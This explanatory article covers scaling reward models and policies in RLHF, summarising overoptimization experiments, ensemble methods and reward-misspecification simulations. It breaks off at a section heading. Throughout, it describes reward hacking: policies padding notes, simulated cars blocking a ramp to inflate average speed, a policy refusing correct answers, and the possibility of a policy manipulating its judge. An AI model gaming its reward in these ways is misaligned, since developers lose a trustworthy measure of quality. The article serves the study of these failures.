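# Scaling the reward model and the policy separately in RLHF

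## The judge, the policy and what it means to enlarge each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which responses are better. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, no program can check whether a letter is tactful, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the second one scores highly.

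The policy is the language model that writes the responses. A judge is any model whose scores or verdicts train the policy, and a reward model is a judge that outputs a single number for a response. The policy and the judge are separate networks, so developers can enlarge one without enlarging the other. Enlarging a network means increasing its number of parameters, or adjustable weights. Researchers disagree about which should grow first, and about whether a larger policy exploits a flawed judge more.

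### One step of training

Suppose a prompt asks for a short note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night. The policy writes the note one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The judge then reads the prompt and the finished note and returns a score, say 1.3. A third network, the reference model, computes its own probability for the same note. It is a copy of the policy from before this stage of training, and its parameters never change. If the policy now gives the note a much higher probability than the reference model does, the training program deducts a penalty from the score.

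An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters. Notes of this kind become more likely if the penalised score beats a baseline, roughly the policy's expected score on that prompt, and less likely if it falls short. The updated policy then responds to another prompt, and the cycle repeats. According to Lambert, a run often lasts for thousands or millions of batches. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) count four networks in the full setup: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and an optional critic that steadies the updates.

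The judge, or reward model, gives the policy only a score, which in the standard setup is a single number for the whole response. It does not rewrite the response or mark which sentences are clumsy.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model usually begins as a language model too. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next token, and attach one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes labellers who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so that one ranking supplied a comparison for every pair in it. The training minimises this loss:

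$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives a response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

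The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If two notes to the neighbour get equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the preferred note raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. A lead of 2 points for the wrong note gives a loss of 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

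Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT developers set theirs so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. A score of 3 from a small reward model therefore does not mean the same thing as a 3 from a large one, and a policy that scores higher on its reward model than another policy does on a different one may still write worse answers.

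### The objective and the KL penalty

Training then looks for the policy that solves the following problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. $P$ is the collection of training prompts, so the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy's starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, or KL distance, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that starting point. It equals the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy writes. A response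 that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to that average, and the distance is zero when training has changed nothing. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this distance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the penalty is there to limit overoptimization of the reward model, the failure described below. The reward model was trained on a particular range of responses, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common since developers began training models on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and that many developers switch the penalty off. Even without the penalty, KL distance is a useful measure of how far a run has gone.

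### Four ways to use a judge

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come from a partly written response. PPO makes a token more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted and less likely when it is worse. It also limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved past a set margin, PPO ignores updates that would move it further in the same direction.

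*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removes the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

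In online direct preference optimization (online DPO), the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the judge only has to pick one. The update then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) contrasts this with offline DPO, which reuses a fixed set of comparisons while the policy changes.

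In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This does not train the policy, but it still shifts the distribution of responses, and researchers can calculate the resulting KL distance using only n.

In all of these, the judge has to distinguish between responses that the policy has written. If a judge gives every response in a GRPO group the same score, the differences are zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, however good or bad the responses were.

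### Measuring overoptimization with a gold judge

A reward model estimates human preference, and training pushes the policy toward whatever raises that estimate. Suppose that in the comparisons about neighbourly notes, the longer note was usually the more considerate one. The reward model could learn that longer notes are better, which is nearly true within its data. The policy would then write longer notes, which would be better at first because they explain more. Eventually it would pad a note about a dog to three pages, and the score would keep rising even as the neighbour liked the notes less. Overoptimization is when further training raises the score from the reward model in use while quality by a better standard declines. Reward hacking is the behaviour itself, here the padding, which earns reward through a flaw in the reward model rather than by doing the task well.

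Detecting the turning point requires a separate evaluation of the policy's responses, repeated at many points in training and for every judge under study. People could do this, but the differences are often small and an accurate estimate takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these labels from people by using a model instead. Their gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth for the experiment. It labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxy judges, the imperfect judges that a policy trains against. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold judge, without using those scores in the optimization.

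Such an experiment produces two curves, the proxy score and the gold score. Overoptimization begins where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold judge can label as many pairs as the researchers' computing power allows, and its scoring never changes, so they can vary the size of the proxy or the amount of its training data and compare the results against a fixed standard.

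The standard is artificial, however. Gao and colleagues point out that their design captures the gap between proxy and gold but not the gap between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. If proxy and gold both overrate long notes, a policy that pads its notes will score well on both, and the experiment will understate the damage. Raychev and colleagues have a similar problem in creative writing. Their gold judge was trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories, and they caution that agreement with those votes does not establish that the judge's preferences are reliable for stories a policy writes later.

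### What counts as a stronger judge or a stronger policy

Adding parameters is the most literal way to enlarge a judge. A larger pretrained network has more knowledge of language and the world, and may detect an insult that a smaller one misses. Developers can also keep the network the same size and train it on more preference data, or on data from more varied prompts. Hou and colleagues also count labels for the individual steps of a solution as something one can scale for the judge.

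Reasoning at scoring time also strengthens a judge. A reasoning judge writes an analysis of the responses before giving its verdict, while an answer-only judge gives the verdict directly. The reasoning takes extra computation for every response but no extra parameters. The judge can also write several analyses and take a majority vote, which uses still more computation.

Developers can also improve the match between the judge and the policy's current outputs. After long training, the policy may write notes unlike any of the early ones the judge learned from. Under the InstructGPT recipe, developers can then collect new comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model and repeat. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar cycle, in which the reward model continues to train on fresh samples from the policy along with a 10% share of older data. Static accuracy, meaning how often a judge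 agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of responses, is a poor measure of this match because the fixed set does not change with the policy.

More parameters and longer training strengthen a policy in different ways. Extra parameters usually give it a better starting point, since a larger pretrained model tends to write better notes before any reward arrives. Longer training moves a policy of any size further from its starting point. Sampling more responses per prompt is similar to longer training because both add optimization against the same judge. A better start can also mean less headroom, the room for improvement a policy has before training, so a large policy may gain little from RLHF and still finish ahead of a small one that gained a lot.

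If a large judge was also trained on more data than a small one, its success is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count alone. A large and a small policy trained for the same number of steps may end at different KL distances, so a difference in how badly they exploit the judge could come from either policy size or KL distance.

### Which should grow first

One intuitive argument for spending money on the judge before the policy is that the judge limits how much the policy can improve. The policy improves only in directions that the judge rewards, so a quality that the judge cannot detect earns nothing. If the judge confuses length with consideration, a better writer is rewarded for padding rather than tact. Enlarging the policy could even do harm, since a more capable writer has more ways to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Lambert similarly notes that sampling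 more responses can improve the best one available, but that this helps only if the reward model can separate good answers from bad.

The opposing intuition is that the policy matters more because it writes every response. If it never produces a tactful note, even the best judge can't select one. Choosing also seems easier than writing. Many people who couldn't write a diplomatic complaint about a dog would recognise one when they read it. A modest judge may therefore be enough to pick out the good responses, and it takes less compute to score each one. Lambert's elicitation theory of post-training offers some support. It holds that pretraining determines most of a model's potential and later training draws it out, though he expects this to apply more to light training recipes than to the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models.

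The two intuitions are compatible in best-of-n. The chosen note can be no better than the best of the n that the policy wrote, and it is worse than that if the judge picks the wrong one. Either the policy's writing or the judge's mistakes can be the main limit, depending on the pair of models. Training is more complicated because the policy's notes change. Early on, the judge may have to tell a rude note from a polite one, which a small model can probably do. Later it has to choose between two good notes, or between a good note and one that only resembles what it learned to reward. A modest judge is enough only if choosing stays easier than writing as the policy improves. Enlarging the judge first makes sense only if training would otherwise lead the policy to notes that the judge still gets wrong.

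## Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimization experiments

How good a reward model needs to be depends partly on how far training will move the policy. Gao and colleagues optimized policies against proxy reward models of different sizes and measured how far each policy could move from its starting point before its gold score began to fall. In a smaller experiment, they kept the reward model fixed and varied the policy's size. They found that the reward model's size had a large effect on overoptimization and the policy's size had almost none, though their evidence about policy size is much more limited.

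### The setup

All the models in the study were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the researchers had already fine-tuned it on human-written answers from the InstructGPT project. The gold judge was InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and used the other 10,000 to compute each proxy's validation loss, which is the training loss measured on comparisons the proxy has not seen. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers excluded two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

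Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

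One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked a response about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 responses, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many prompts.

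### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the square root of the KL distance, which they called $d$. For best-of-n they could calculate the KL distance directly as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing among 1,000 responses gives about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL distance when the logarithms are natural ones), so $d$ is about 2.4. The formulas that fitted the gold score best were:

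$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective, which has the same symbol. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method.

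The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the researchers expect it to fail very close to that point. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

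The peak of each curve shows how much a judge can teach before overoptimization begins. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the location of the peak, and substituting that distance into the formula gives the height:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

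A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but under the paper's formula, $\alpha/2\beta$ is the distance at which the score peaks.

For RL, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At that point the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. For example, with the invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.30$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 10.3$ with a gain of 3.1. Lowering $\beta$ by one sixth, to 0.25, moves the peak to $d \approx 20.1$ and raises the gain to 5.0, so the policy can move almost twice as far before the gold score starts to fall. In the best-of-n formula, the same cut would raise both the distance and the gain at the peak by only 20%.

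The example also shows why training length matters when comparing judges. If a developer stops both runs at $d = 10$, the gain is 3.1 with the weaker judge and 4.2 with the stronger one, which misses part of the stronger judge's advantage. If both runs continue to $d = 20.1$, the gain is 5.0 with the stronger judge but only 2.0 with the weaker one, because the policy is then well past the point where the weaker judge's gain peaks.

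In best-of-n, overoptimization can be hard to reach. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again invented values, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to $d = 5$, which would take roughly 200 billion responses, since KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. If a best-of-n experiment shows no decline, n may have been too small.

KL distance is also a poor way to compare RL with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that RL needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each RL update starts from the policy that the last update produced. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a higher peak gold score.

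### What a larger judge changed

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell, and the peak was higher. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In RL, the researchers could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy, and larger proxies mainly lowered $\beta$. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a coefficient by about the same amount. Such a trend cannot continue forever, because $\beta$ would eventually reach zero and the formula would then have no peak.

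The researchers interpreted the coefficients using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had earlier divided the ways this can happen into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues connected two of them to $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Selecting responses with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is:

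$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have half the variance of the quality, each extra point of proxy score brings two thirds of a point of quality on average. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but keeps rising, so such noise cannot explain a decline. The researchers therefore linked the noise to $\alpha$. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and they attributed the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to noise.

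Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, as with the note about a dog that grew to three pages. The researchers expect this to be the main cause of the decline, and they link it to $\beta$. In their interpretation, a larger reward model helps mainly because its scores are more accurate on unfamiliar responses.

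That explanation fits the curves, but the experiments did not test it directly. It also relies on the slope of the proxy score, which the researchers could not model well. A third kind, causal Goodhart, would look much like noise in these experiments. It arises when a feature such as length correlates with quality but does not cause it, perhaps because informative notes tend to be long. Adding length then does not improve quality.

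In an experiment with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, a KL penalty did not substitute for a better reward model. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop sooner along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

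### What a larger policy changed

In the policy experiment, the researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter proxy for both. They saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The repetition is useful because the first proxy was far smaller than either policy, while the second was between them in size.

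The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, as would be expected if it had less room to improve. Hou and colleagues later saw the same pattern at larger sizes. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. A smaller gain does not show whether the larger policy exploited the reward model more.

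Two of Gao and colleagues' other measures come closer to measuring exploitation. The first was the KL distance at which the gold score peaked. They had expected the larger policy to peak substantially earlier, as happens with a smaller reward model, but the two policies peaked at almost the same distance. The second was the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, which shows how much of the apparent improvement was false. This gap was also almost the same for both policies. The larger policy moved away from its starting point more slowly, covering less KL distance than the smaller one in the same number of RL steps.

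The researchers offer a possible explanation based on earlier work that treats RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score, so the starting policy acts as a prior and the scores act as evidence. A larger policy may have a better prior because it imitates the human-written answers more accurately, but the same evidence could shift larger and smaller policies by a similar amount. The earlier work concerned runs with a KL penalty, which these runs lacked, but the researchers argue that the two cases are equivalent in their setting because the penalty acted like early stopping.

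The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the experiment behind it was small. It tested only two policies, one five times the size of the other, while the reward models covered a thousandfold range of sizes. With two policies, the researchers could not tell a flat trend from a gradual one, and they say a more careful study might find trends they missed.

The researchers also doubted that their models were capable of adversarial Goodhart, the fourth kind, in which a policy manipulates its judge. They warned that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can do this. Results from GPT-3-era models are therefore weak evidence about much more capable ones. The pattern does not always hold even among modern small models. Raychev and colleagues found that in creative writing, the largest policy declined earliest under reasoning judges.

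### More preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data for a 12-million-parameter proxy, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of data amount and proxy size. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed a less clean trend with data than with proxy size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not cross this threshold with much less data, though they generally improved faster once past it. The researchers note that some of their other internal results contradicted this threshold finding, so it may be specific to this setup. Repeating the same data helped little. Averaged across proxy sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it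 only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) look for the missing scaling law for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance the policy is allowed to move. The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$.

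The reasoning starts from a simplified model in which every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is, for large $m$, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about the rest, so it can support a gain of only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. The KL limit works in a similar way. A policy that may move $K$ nats can do about as well as one that picks the best of $e^K$ responses, which gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The full bound is:

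$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in gold reward, and $p$ is the probability that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. A higher $p$ means that comparisons for one prompt are more useful for others. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound. They recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A policy that moves less than this misses some of the possible gain, and one that moves more risks overoptimization.

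To test the law, the researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached in best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. The law implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

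The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. The test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. With noise added to reverse about a third of the labels, the fits explained only around 95% of the variation. The search also stopped at 8,192 responses per prompt, or about 8 nats, so a strong proxy's true peak may lie beyond that range.

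The study provides less evidence about judge size. The same curve fitted proxies of all three sizes, explaining 98.9% of the variation at 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2% at 4 billion in the noise-free best-of-n runs. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much a larger judge gains. Aouad and colleagues offer no law for how the gain depends on judge size, and judge size does not appear in their bound. The bound applies to any method of using the comparisons, so within their model no judge can exceed it, however large. But the model leaves out what a judge learned in pretraining, so a judge in it has no information about a response that the comparisons did not cover.

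The study also does not test policy size, because all the responses came from one 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers applied best-of-n to these fixed responses and also reweighted them to approximate RL with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. They suggest testing policy training and human preferences next.

### Fresh comparisons during training

With their RL law, Gao and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains by stopping periodically to retrain the judge on the policy's current responses. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes a gain of $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$. The total is then:

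$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds a gain of $\beta d\log k$. It therefore counteracts the losses linked to $\beta$ but not those linked to $\alpha$, which makes sense if $\beta$ reflects unfamiliar responses. If the formula held exactly, the peak would also be $k$ times further out and $k$ times higher. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.30$, three rounds would raise the best gain from 3.1 to 9.3. The researchers did not expect this to hold for large $k$, because the law must fail once each round becomes very short.

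In later simulations, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold judge, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most robust approach, although it gave the policy less freedom to improve. The formula instead assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended.

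### Several judges at once

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this were exactly true, a developer could choose between a larger reward model and more data by comparing the resulting validation losses, and would have little reason to train a second reward model with the same loss as the first.

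Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that the rule fails when validation losses differ only slightly. They trained several 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The small differences in validation loss did not predict which proxies would be overoptimized. The proxy with the highest loss showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons could also behave differently. Two that differed in their pretraining seed chose different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

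An ensemble of equally accurate proxy reward models might catch errors that a single model would miss, if the models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores of five proxies. The simplest was to take the mean. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so a response loses reward when its scores differ.

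Suppose five judges give a padded note scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −0.6. The mean is 1.46, so the policy still earns a good reward for padding. The worst-case score is −0.6, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0.92. If the fifth judge also likes padding and gives the note 2.1, the mean rises to 2.0 and the worst-case score to 1.8. The variance is then too small to matter, so none of the three methods penalises the padding.

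Coste and colleagues used open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In many runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They reproduced the main trends that Gao and colleagues had reported for proxy size and data, so the trends were not peculiar to the GPT-3 family. For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative methods showed no overoptimization in this setting, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy.

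Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The conservative ensemble methods reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance. Using an ensemble gave a benefit on top of that from using a larger reward model, even when each member had 1.3 billion parameters. Policies improved more slowly against these large reward models, so the researchers doubled the number of PPO steps for them. Comparing them at equal steps would have understated what the larger models could do.

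Ensembles have been proposed as a cheaper alternative to a larger reward model, because a developer can fine-tune several copies of one pretrained network without pretraining a bigger one. However, copies of one network share more of their mistakes than separately pretrained networks do. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and compared ensembles of these with ensembles of copies. In a summarization task, they measured how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n result to the starting policy's output. The rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for an ensemble of copies and 90% for an ensemble of separately pretrained networks. But pretraining each network separately loses much of the saving.

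Even separate pretraining did not remove the shared mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before, and those trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that reward models disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. If so, an ensemble is least informative about the unfamiliar responses that Gao and colleagues blame for the decline.

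Newer work has found the same limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that adding judges with correlated errors adds little information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a policy against several evaluator models and checked it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. Judges can also share a mistake that makes them too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that doubted a certain kind of correct answer. The policy learned to refuse to give such answers even when it knew them, and replacing the single judge with a jury did not stop the refusals.

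## Whether a larger policy exploits a flawed reward more

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no more overoptimization with a policy of 6 billion parameters than with one of 1.2 billion. But earlier the same year, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had reported that larger policies often earned more of a faulty reward and did worse at the intended task.

Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward model. Pan and colleagues trained small networks to drive simulated cars or set insulin doses, using faulty rewards they wrote by hand as formulas. Most newer experiments on the question use software tests as the reward, so they don't involve a learned reward model either.

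### Hand-written rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues used four existing simulations. In one, the policy drives some of the cars on a road shared with simulated human drivers. In another, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a pandemic. In the third, it sets insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game *River Raid*.

For each simulation, the researchers wrote a true reward, which expressed what a designer would want, and at least one faulty reward, which they used to train the policy. Of the nine faulty rewards, some included the right considerations but gave too little weight to one of them, such as smooth driving. Others used a related quantity instead of the intended one, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured speed on only part of the road.

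The main experiments varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. The researchers also made policies more capable by training the Atari policy for longer, giving the driving policy finer control over its cars, and giving the pandemic policy more test results so that it could better estimate who was infected.

With five of the nine faulty rewards, larger policies earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the fall was sudden. The paper calls this a phase transition, meaning that the policy's behaviour changes in kind at a certain size. The other ways of adding capability gave broadly similar results. Longer training in the Atari game raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Finer control and more test results left the faulty reward about the same while the true reward fell, though only slightly in the pandemic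 simulation.

One of the sudden changes happened in a task with a highway and an on-ramp. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the faulty reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller policies let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp so that traffic on the highway never slowed down.

Stopping cars on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average commute longer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, and every trip is 1.2 kilometres long. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 24 metres per second and each trip takes 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 20 travel at 28 metres per second. The average speed across all 22 cars rises to 25.5 metres per second, so the faulty reward goes up by 6%. The moving cars finish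 in 43 seconds, but the two on the ramp are still waiting when the simulation ends after 10 minutes. The average commute is then 94 seconds, almost twice as long as when the ramp cars merge.

In this example, blocking the ramp gets more reward than merging only if it speeds up the highway traffic by more than 10%. A policy that blocks clumsily and speeds traffic up by 5% therefore gets less reward than one that merges. Once a policy can exceed 10%, blocking becomes its best strategy, so a small improvement in control produces a large change in behaviour. In the real experiment, Pan and colleagues collected 23 policies for the highway merge and classed 7 of them as problematic.

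The faulty and true rewards could correlate positively across a policy's runs even when training on the faulty one did harm, so a simple check of the faulty rewards would not have revealed the danger.

In some of the simulations, whether the larger policy was exploiting a flaw depends on what the goal should be. The larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward because it also included the political damage from acting before an outbreak was visible. The larger insulin policies reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which lowered the true reward because it was based on the cost of treatment. Someone who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger policy in both cases.

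In one of the Atari experiments, by contrast, larger policies did better on both the faulty reward and the true one. The faulty reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies steered better, which helped them survive longer and score more points by passing more checkpoints.

These networks also started with no knowledge of their tasks, so a larger network was mainly better at fitting whatever reward it received. A larger language model usually starts out better at the task, so its size could help it do the task as intended as well as exploit the reward.

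### Language models trained on one flawed test suite

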